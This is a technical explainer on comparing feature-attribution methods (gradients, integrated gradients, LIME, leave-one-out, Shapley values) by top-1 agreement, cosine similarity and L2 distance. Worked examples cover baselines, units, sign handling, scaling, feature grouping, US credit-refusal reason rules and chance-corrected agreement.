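# Measuring agreement between feature-attribution methods: top-ranked feature, cosine similarity and L2 distance

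## Attribution vectors and what agreement between them means

A feature-attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its importance to that output. The features may be columns of a table, words of a sentence or pixels of an image. The numbers, listed in a fixed order, form an attribution vector. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two of them often produce different vectors for the same output of the same model. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. They measure the difference mainly to test a method that needs little computation against one that needs more, and to find out whether a conclusion depends on the choice of method.

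Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by the formula 3 × income − 2 × debt + years in the current job. An applicant has income 4, debt 3 and 2 years in the job, which gives a score of 8. The average applicant has income 2, debt 1 and 2 years in the job, which gives a score of 6. We use the average applicant as the baseline, the input that stands for a feature being absent. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the baseline gives the attribution vector (6, −4, 0). Higher income added 6 to the score, higher debt subtracted 4, and job tenure made no difference because it equals the average. The entries sum to 2, the difference between the two scores. This property is called completeness.

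Three common measures of agreement use only the vectors. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which two methods give the highest score to the same feature. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. If another method gave the loan applicant (3, −2, 1) instead of (6, −4, 0), income would still be the top feature, and the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and an L2 distance of 3.7. A vector used as the standard for the others is called the reference attribution, written r.

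### How the methods compute their scores

The vector (3, −2, 1) is the gradient of the loan model, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves by a very small amount. Gradients take little compute, but they depend only on how the model behaves very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this limitation in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

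Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness. In practice, they require about 20 to 300 gradient computations per input.

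LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to copies close to the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution vector.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values also work by switching features off. Write N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The leave-one-out score of feature i is the change in output when that feature alone disappears:

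$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It is the feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds to a set S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Leave-one-out uses only the bracketed term in which S contains every other feature.

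Computing the full average requires 2<sup>d</sup> evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practitioners estimate it. Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contributions across them. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It fits a LIME-style regression with a specific weighting, heaviest on very small and very large sets. They proved that with this weighting, no penalty term and all sets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights, chosen heuristically, do not have this property. In practice, KernelSHAP also uses only a sample of the sets.

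On the loan model, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all return (6, −4, 0) when they use the average applicant as the baseline. They agree because the model is linear, so the effect of one feature never depends on another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this agreement as a sanity check. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients and SHAP (the name Lundberg and Lee gave to Shapley-based attributions) are analytically identical, so their rank correlation must be 1.

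### Two games with two features

The methods give different attributions once features interact, even with only two features. In the AND game, the output is 1 only if both features are present. In the OR game, it is 1 if either is present.

| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

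The AND function of two features outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature from the full set drops the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the first feature adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each feature scores 0.5. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, a study of Shapley values for language models, use this example to prove that leave-one-out violates completeness, because its scores sum to 2 although the output rises by only 1.

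In the OR game, removing one feature changes nothing because the other still holds the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0 even though the output depends entirely on these two features. Redundant inputs in a real model, such as the same measurement in two columns, can also get zero scores this way. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each, because the feature added first contributes 1, the second contributes 0, and the values average over both orders. Since the Shapley vector is the same for both games, it doesn't show whether the features work together or duplicate each other. The cosine similarity between the leave-one-out and Shapley vectors is 1 in the AND game and undefined in the OR game, while the L2 distance is the same in both.

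The interaction between two features is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is the pair's effect beyond the sum of the two solo effects. It is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The leave-one-out score is a feature's solo effect plus the whole interaction, and the Shapley value is the solo effect plus half of it. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, extend this to any number of features. They call the solo effect "pure", the Shapley value "partial" and the leave-one-out score "full", according to how much of the interactions each one includes.

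The choice of effect can change the sign of a feature's attribution in a trained model. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it lowers the score by itself and raises it next to "bad" and "enjoyable". Anyone who reports a single number for "but" is choosing among these effects, perhaps without noticing.

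### Approximations and different quantities

Researchers use agreement measures for two different purposes, and the purpose affects how a score should be read. One is to check an approximation against the quantity it approximates. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for simulations run by language-model agents. Its check used four agents over five time steps, which gave twenty scores, few enough to compute exact Shapley values as a reference for the sampled estimates. Cosine similarity rose with the sample size and typically exceeded 0.99 at 1,000 samples. Any shortfall from 1 here is error in the estimates, which more sampling reduces.

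Leave-one-out and Shapley values define attribution differently, so they can disagree even when both are computed exactly. In the AND game, leave-one-out gives (1, 1) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), and more computation would not reduce the difference.

One experiment can involve both jobs. Naudot and colleagues gave a language model lists of symptoms, asked for the likely disease, and treated each symptom as a feature. They took the standard Shapley computation as the "gold standard" and used cosine similarity to compare it with three variants that need less computation: one that stores and reuses the model's answer for each set of symptoms, one restricted to a sliding window of three symptoms, and leave-one-out. The stored-answer version stayed the most stable as the number of symptoms changed, while leave-one-out fluctuated notably. The stored-answer version applies the Shapley formula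 itself, so any similarity below 1 reflects randomness in the model's answers. For leave-one-out, it reflects both that randomness and a difference in what the score measures. This is a fair reason not to use leave-one-out as a stand-in for Shapley values, but it isn't evidence that leave-one-out misreports the effect of removing a symptom.

Some methods fall between the two cases. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows, samples sets of features and scores each feature by the average value of the sets that include it minus the average value of those that exclude it. The paper describes this as a proxy for Shapley values rather than the exact weighted formula. More samples would remove the noise, but the scores would still differ from Shapley values because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. The difference of averages treats all sets alike, much as the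 Banzhaf value, another index from game theory, does.

### When disagreement is not an error

Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), which is the AND game in continuous form. Integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature changes along the second path. Each vector is correct for its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues keep the baseline fixed at (0, 0) and vary the method, using the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Switching features on and off reproduces the AND game, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients give (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. They found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result, which seems right, since the axioms that would decide between them are also a choice.

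In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) define disagreement between explanations of the same target, which fixes whether they explain a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and whether they use individual features or groups. Two such explanations disagree if and only if they differ because of the choice of masking or the choice of interaction. Masking is how a method represents an absent feature. It can insert one baseline value, average over values from the whole dataset (marginal masking), or average over the values that are plausible given the features still present (conditional masking). The interaction choice is between pure, partial and full effects.

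One example is the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and X₄ tends to follow X₃. With marginal masking, the pure effect of X₁ is zero because X₂ averages to zero, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. X₄ doesn't interact with any other feature, but its effect depends on the masking. Marginal masking gives 2x₄, and conditional masking adds the expected value of X₃ given X₄.

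Herbinger and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement disappears when its supposed cause, interactions between features, is removed. They used a decision tree up to three levels deep to split hourly bicycle-rental data into regions with weaker interactions. On held-out data, the gap between pure and full effects on single predictions fell to 3 or 4 percent of its original size for all three model types they tried. Some reduction was certain because the algorithm searches for splits that shrink this gap. But such a large reduction with at most eight regions is hard to explain if one of the methods had been computing its scores badly.

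The definition is narrower than ordinary usage. It leaves out sampling noise, and it builds on a framework by Fumagalli and colleagues that only partly covers LIME. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) uses "disagreement" for any variation in attributions for the same prediction, even when it comes from the settings of a single method, and notes that different baselines can suit different scientific questions.

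### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is how similar two explanations are, while faithfulness is how well an explanation's scores reflect what the model computes. Two methods can agree because both are faithful or because they share a flaw, and the agreement score does not distinguish these cases. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods for explanations from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), many researchers validate a new method against SHAP. The catalogue also cites Kumar and colleagues, who cautioned in 2020 that such a comparison may pass on shared biases and gives limited evidence of correctness.

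*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* therefore measures agreement and faithfulness separately. It computes rank correlations between attribution methods, then sets one internal feature at a time to zero in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and records how the output changes. This intervention tests the model directly, which comparing two attribution vectors cannot do. But it is a leave-one-out test, so on the OR game it would find no effect for either feature and would favour the vector (0, 0). A faithfulness test thus depends on how it masks features and handles interactions, and it favours attribution methods that make the same choices.

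## Sign, units and scaling before the comparison

Before computing any measure of agreement, a researcher has to decide what units the scores are in, whether to keep their signs, how to scale them and what counts as one feature. One of these decisions alone can change a cosine similarity from 0 to 1.

### Units

In the loan example, the gradient (3, −2, 1) and the contributions (6, −4, 0) had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but that figure depends on the unit for income. If an income of 4 means 40,000 dollars and the bank starts recording income in thousands, the applicant's income becomes 40 and its weight becomes 0.3. The model's predictions don't change, but its gradient becomes (0.3, −2, 1), because a gradient measures change in output per unit of input. The contributions stay at (6, −4, 0), because income's distance from the baseline grows tenfold while its weight shrinks tenfold. The cosine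 similarity falls to 0.60, the L2 distance rises from 3.7 to 6.1, and the gradient's top feature changes from income to years in the job.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all measure contributions in the units of the model's output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls gradients "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing each kind separately. Multiplying each entry of a gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline converts the gradient to output units.

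Attributions also depend on the units of the output. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 0 at the baseline and rise by 2 for each of two features. On the log-odds scale, leave-one-out and Shapley values both give (2, 2). The probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so leave-one-out gives (0.10, 0.10) and Shapley values give (0.24, 0.24). The methods disagree on the probability scale because the conversion makes the features interact.

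Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, express feature attributions in log-odds so that cosine similarity is meaningful. They recorded 12 features of 9,191 attempts at software tasks by six agent systems, including the number of steps, the length of messages in characters and the share of steps with errors. They trained a classifier to predict success from these features, computed a SHAP vector for each attempt, and measured each agent's behavioral consistency by the average cosine similarity between its vectors. Step counts and character lengths are in different units, but the SHAP vectors express the effects of both in log-odds of success, which in the paper's words makes cosine "well-posed".

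With SHAP values, the average ranged from 0.07 to 0.83 across the six systems. When Banerjee and Raichura instead used the raw features, each expressed in standard deviations, the range narrowed to 0.28 to 0.54 and the gap between proprietary and open-source systems disappeared. Both versions put the features in a common unit, so units alone can't explain the difference. SHAP values also weight each feature by its effect on predicted success, and the classifier that produced those weights was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.69 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

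### Baselines and data preprocessing

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some are poor. They sort the methods into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Change in output per unit of input |
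| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, LRP | Contribution relative to a baseline built into the method, often zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a baseline that the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Contribution relative to the average prediction, using many baselines |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and DeepLIFT pass scores back from the output through the network, layer by layer. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over many baselines, and expected gradients does the same with integrated gradients.

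In one example, the outcome equals X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, a perfectly fitted model gives X₁ a contribution of 1 and X₂ a contribution of 2 when measured from a baseline of zero, but 1 and 0 when measured from the feature averages, so the more important of the two features changes with the baseline. But across many cases, switching from zero to the averages only lowers every X₂ score by 2, so the correlation between the old and new X₂ scores is exactly 1.

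Koenen and Wright used this kind of correlation as their measure. They simulated outcomes as the sum of 12 separate, equally strong feature effects plus noise, trained a neural network on the data, and correlated each feature's attribution scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. They repeated every setting 200 times. For continuous features, they compared no scaling, z-scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), and division by the largest absolute value. For categorical features, they compared four encodings, including integer codes and one-hot columns (a separate 0-or-1 column for each category).

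Gradients failed to track the true effects in every setting, and for categorical features the correlations were sometimes negative. Methods with a zero baseline did well on z-scored data. Without scaling, or after division by the maximum, they became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex, probably because zero was no longer a typical value. Using feature averages as the baseline largely fixed the problem. The networks fitted about equally well under all three scalings, with an average R² of 0.91 to 0.92 for linear effects and 0.57 to 0.60 for effects with jumps, so poorer model fit does not explain the drop in accuracy and stability. With z-scores and common encodings, nearly all the contribution methods agreed.

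This is good evidence that baselines cause much of the disagreement, but it has two limits. Shifting or rescaling a feature's scores doesn't change the correlation, but a shift can change top-1 agreement, cosine similarity and L2 distance. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Koenen and Wright found high correlations of this kind even though the rankings disagreed. The simulated data also contained no interactions, so they can't show how much disagreement comes from interactions in real data.

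### Signed and absolute scores

Suppose one method gives (3, −3) and another gives (3, 3). The treatment of the minus sign decides whether they agree.

| Treatment | Vectors compared | Cosine similarity | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep signs | (3, −3) and (3, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| Take absolute values | (3, 3) and (3, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| Set negative scores to zero | (3, 0) and (3, 3) | 0.71 | 3 |

Taking absolute values can also change the top-ranked feature. With scores of (2, −5), the first feature ranks highest by raw score, but the second ranks highest by absolute value.

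Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested how much information the sign of an attribution score carries. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, and derived reference attributions from the system's equations. The sign separated the families of methods most sharply. They summed absolute values over the three outputs to draw their maps, but used signed scores to evaluate the methods.

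Discarding the sign has also changed the result of a test of integrated gradients. In a model-randomisation test, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and expect the attributions to change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that integrated gradients failed the original test, which used absolute values, but passed when other researchers repeated it with signed scores.

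Absolute values are defensible when the question is which features affect the output, regardless of direction. Koenen and Wright ran such a test with 20 features, only 10 of which influenced the outcome, and checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute scores. Plain gradients identified them almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features, although they had failed to track contributions.

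A comparison may also include a method that never gives negative scores, such as class activation mapping (CAM), which highlights the image regions that support a class. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values for all 13 methods it compares, while *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only the positive scores. Keeping only positive scores matches CAM better, because taking absolute values would turn evidence against the class into evidence for it. Absolute values suit attention maps better, because these highlight important regions whichever class they support.

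Anyone who averages several runs of a sampled method should average before taking absolute values. If an irrelevant feature scores 1 in one run and −1 in the next, its average score is 0, but its average absolute score is 1.

### Scaling the scores

Two methods with the same units may still produce scores of very different sizes, so researchers often rescale the vectors before comparing them. The loan contributions (6, −4, 0) illustrate four common rescaling schemes.

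| Scheme | Result | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit norm: divide by the vector's length | (0.83, −0.55, 0) | Overall size |
| Divide by the sum of absolute scores | (0.60, −0.40, 0) | Overall size |
| Divide by the largest absolute score | (1, −0.67, 0) | Overall size |
| Min-max: subtract the minimum, then divide by the range | (1, 0, 0.40) | Overall size, sign and zero point |

Dividing a whole attribution vector by a positive number doesn't change its top-ranked feature or its cosine similarity to any other vector. The L2 distance does depend on the divisor. After unit-norm scaling, it can be calculated from cosine similarity and vice versa. With the other divisors, it also depends on how many features share the attribution. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores makes diffuse attributions look similar, while dividing by the maximum makes them look far apart. For example, suppose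 two methods each spread their scores evenly over 50 of 100 features, with no feature in common. The L2 distance is 1.41 after unit-norm scaling, 0.2 after division by the sum and 10 after division by the maximum. If each method instead assigned its whole score to one feature, different for each method, the distance would be 1.41 under all three schemes.

Sometimes the difference in overall size between two attribution vectors matters, and rescaling removes it. For example, all three divisors make the leave-one-out and Shapley vectors of the AND game identical, although the leave-one-out vector is twice as long. Rescaling each input separately also magnifies noise, since (0.01, −0.01) becomes as long as (5, −5). Using one divisor per method, computed over the whole dataset, avoids magnifying noise in this way and keeps inputs with large attributions distinct from inputs with small ones.

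Min-max scaling distorts the attributions more. In the loan example, it assigns 0 to debt, which lowered the applicant's score by 4, and 0.40 to job tenure, which had no effect. Adding 10 to every entry of the loan vector produces (16, 6, 10), whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.50, but min-max scaling turns both vectors into (1, 0, 0.40). It preserves the order of the features, so top-1 agreement does not change.

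Nishankar and colleagues apply min-max scaling after taking absolute values, so that their metrics assess where the scores lie in the image and not how large they are. This is less harmful, because it is the same as dividing by the maximum if at least one pixel scores 0. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) points out another weakness, that min-max scaling uses only the two extreme values. One outlying pixel can squeeze all the others into a narrow range.

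*AttributionLab* (2023) preserves signs by dividing positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one. That keeps every score between −1 and 1, but it turns (6, −0.1) into (1, −1), so a negligible negative effect looks as strong as the main positive one.

Dividing scores by their signed sum is unreliable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, even though completeness lets the results be read as shares of the change in output. Suppose one method gives (5, −4.9) and another gives (5, −5.1). These vectors are 0.2 apart, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. Their sums are 0.1 and −0.1, so division gives (50, −49) and (−50, 51), which are 141 apart with a cosine similarity of almost −1. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores instead gives (0.505, −0.495) and (0.495, −0.505), which are still close.

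Even a reasonable choice of scaling can change a conclusion. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a classifier on US census data to predict high income, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin and measured how much the attribution to age changed for 120 people. The SHAP scores were in units of probability and the LIME scores were slopes per standard deviation, so Patel divided both by the sum of absolute scores before comparing them. With three bins of roughly equal population, the median change in LIME's raw score was 1.15 times the change from simply re-running LIME. After division, this ratio fell just below 1. The median overlap of the top three features was 1.00 in every condition, so a measure based only on the top of the ranking would have missed the effect on either scale.

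Normalising scores by division also does not turn a slope into a contribution. In Patel's experiment, SHAP's normalised scores changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. Patel notes that the definitions may explain part of this difference, because SHAP values must add up to the change in output, while the constant term in LIME's regression can absorb that change.

### Grouping features

Two vectors must cover the same features before they can be compared, which often means merging scores. One-hot encoding turned the 12 features in Patel's data into 106 columns for the classifier. Occupation alone would have had 15 scores, and a ranking of columns would not have shown how important occupation was as a whole. Patel therefore applied both explanation methods to the 12 original features. Koenen and Wright instead computed a score for each column and added up the scores belonging to each feature.

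For Shapley values, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it "a common misconception" that adding up the columns' values gives the original feature's value. Suppose a language model reads three tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is 1 only if all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the last two tokens form one word, adding their values gives (1/3, 2/3) for the two words. But if that word is treated as a single player, so that its tokens are always added or removed together, the values are (1/2, 1/2). The cosine similarity between the two results is 0.95, but the sum ranks the second word first when the two words should tie.

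*groupShapley* (2021) treats each group, whether a set of one-hot columns or a stretch of a time series, as one player from the start. Its results equal the sums of the members' individual scores if no interaction involves two or more members of a group and a feature outside it. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) points out that grouping can also change the scores of features outside the group, as when the first token's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Integrated gradients scores can safely be added because grouping features doesn't change the path from the baseline to the input.

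In images, the group is often a patch of pixels. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* compared patches about 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide in a model that detects floods on radar images. Larger patches received larger scores, because replacing more of the image changes the prediction more. Rescaling can correct this difference in scores, but it can't recover which part of a large patch mattered.

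Language models also represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient methods score each number separately. *GlobEnc* (2022) combines these scores into one token score by taking the norm of gradient times input. If a token's embedding has two numbers, with scores of 3 and −3, the norm is 4.2 and the sum is 0. The sum preserves completeness and the sign of the token's effect. The norm is never negative, so a token that lowers the output looks the same as one that raises it, and even unrelated explanations tend to have a cosine similarity well above 0.

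## Agreement on the top-ranked feature

Many readers of an explanation look only at the feature in first place. Top-1 agreement measures how often two methods would show such a reader the same feature. Over a dataset of n inputs, it is calculated as follows:

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j a^{(t)}_j=\arg\max_j b^{(t)}_j\Big]$$

Here a and b are the two methods' vectors for input t, and arg max is the position of the highest entry. The bold 1 equals 1 if the two positions match and 0 if they don't.

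Researchers must decide what "highest" means. In the loan vector (6, −4, 0), income ranks first by both signed and absolute score. But if the bank refused this applicant, the main reason would be debt, the only feature that lowered the applicant's score. Researchers comparing reasons for refusal should therefore rank features from the most negative score upwards. Absolute scores are suitable when the direction of a feature's effect doesn't matter.

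Ties also need a rule, because most software returns the first of several equal entries, which can produce false agreement. In the OR game, leave-one-out gives (0, 0), meaning no effect for either feature, and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). Such software would return feature 1 as the top feature for both methods, although neither method ranks it above feature 2.

A fairer rule gives partial credit, equal to the probability that the methods would match if each broke its ties at random. This gives (0.5, 0.5) a score of one half against (0.7, 0.3), but also only one half against itself. A stricter rule counts a match only when both methods have the same set of top-ranked features, including ties. It scores (0.5, 0.5) as 1 against itself but 0 against (0.7, 0.3). An all-zero vector has no top feature under either rule, so researchers should leave such inputs out and report how many there were.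 Sampled methods rarely produce exact ties, so it makes sense to treat their scores as tied when they differ by less than the sampling error.

### Uses that depend on one reason

Top-1 agreement depends only on the order of the scores, so a researcher can compare methods whose scores differ in size without choosing how to normalize them. The units of the features still matter, since recording income in thousands changed which feature ranked first in the loan model's gradient. The result is also easy to report, because readers can understand "the two methods gave the same main reason for 83 of 100 applicants" without an explanation of angles or distances.

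The measure is best suited to cases where someone acts on one reason or very few. US lenders must give such reasons when they refuse credit, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a statement of reasons must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

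The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires no particular number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must include every factor that was a principal reason but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Applicants receive a short list of factors without the size of each one's effect, and top-1 agreement covers only the first factor listed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation define "principal reason" well, so it is unclear how far down the scores a factor can be and still count as one.

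Recent changes in US policy have left this requirement in place. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes that took effect in July 2026, and none concerns the statement of reasons. However, in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, so the regulation and its commentary are the texts to rely on.

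The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose its reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different top reasons. Suppose the bank with the loan formula refuses someone with income 1, debt 2 and 1 year in the job, whose score is 0.

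| Comparison group | Average income, debt, years | Contributions | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2, 1, 2 | (−3, −2, −1) | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | (−1.5, −3, 0) | Debt |

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to show that the top-ranked feature for one applicant changed with the comparison group, even though the model stayed the same. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their credit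 on average.

Lenders can also choose the attribution method. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed Baseline Shapley, which gives absent features the values of a reference applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examined a US bank's proposal to rank notices of a fixed length by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. It concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. Two lenders could therefore follow the same rule in good faith and give an applicant different first reasons.

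### What the measure leaves out

Top-1 agreement reduces two vectors to a yes or a no, so very different pairs can get the same verdict.

| Vectors | Top-1 verdict | Cosine similarity | L2 distance | What the verdict omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | Disagree | 0.9997 | 0.01 | The margin is tiny |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Agree | 0.65 | 0.69 | Only one method finds a dominant feature |
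| (5, 4, −4) and (5, −4, 4) | Agree | −0.12 | 11.3 | The other features have opposite effects |
| (6, −4, 0) and (0.06, −0.04, 0) | Agree | 1 | 7.1 | One vector is 100 times as long |
| (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 0), by absolute score | Agree | −0.92 | 10 | The top feature has opposite effects |

The margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest score, determines how much error the scores can contain before the agreement result changes. In the first row the margin is 0.01, so a little sampling noise could reverse the result. A low agreement rate may therefore mean that the methods contradict each other, or that many inputs have no clear top feature.

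Changes below the top-ranked feature do not affect this measure. In Patel's census experiment, grouping ages into three bins changed SHAP's score for age by a median of about 5 percent of the total attribution. This was enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not at the top, so someone who reads only the main reason would see no difference.

### Agreement by chance

Two methods that chose features at random would sometimes agree. If each independently picked one of d features with equal probability, they would agree on 1/d of inputs, or 10 percent for ten features. Real methods seldom spread their choices so evenly. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the share of inputs on which the first method puts feature j on top, and q<sub>j</sub> the same share for the second method. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, the expected agreement is

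$$P_e=\sum_{j=1}^{d}p_j\,q_j$$

When both methods have the same shares, P<sub>e</sub> is at least 1/d, and it approaches 1 as one feature's share approaches 1. It can fall below 1/d only if the methods tend to rank different features first.

Suppose both methods name income for 80 percent of applicants and debt for the other 20 percent. Independent choice would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so an observed agreement of 75 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare human raters, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

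$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.75-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.22$$

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative below chance. The counts for 1,000 applicants in this example are below, with the counts expected from independent choice in brackets.

| | Second method names income | Second method names debt |
|---|---|---|
| First method names income | 675 (640) | 125 (160) |
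| First method names debt | 125 (160) | 75 (40) |

When the two methods agree, the top-ranked feature is nearly always income. At least one method ranks debt first for 325 applicants, but both do for only 75 of them (23 percent), compared with 11 percent if the methods chose independently. A rule that ranked income first for everyone, regardless of the model, would agree with each method on 80 percent of applicants. This is higher than the 75 percent agreement between the two methods, but the rule's kappa is 0.

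The number of inputs matters too. With 1,000 applicants, the difference between 75 and 68 percent is well outside sampling error. With 100, a 95 percent confidence interval around the observed rate would be about 67 to 83 percent, which includes the chance level.

Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, even when both methods are correct. If the model relies on income for most applicants, both methods are right to name it, but kappa measures only whether they agree about which applicants are exceptions. It is also undefined when both methods name the same feature for every input, because P<sub>e</sub> is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

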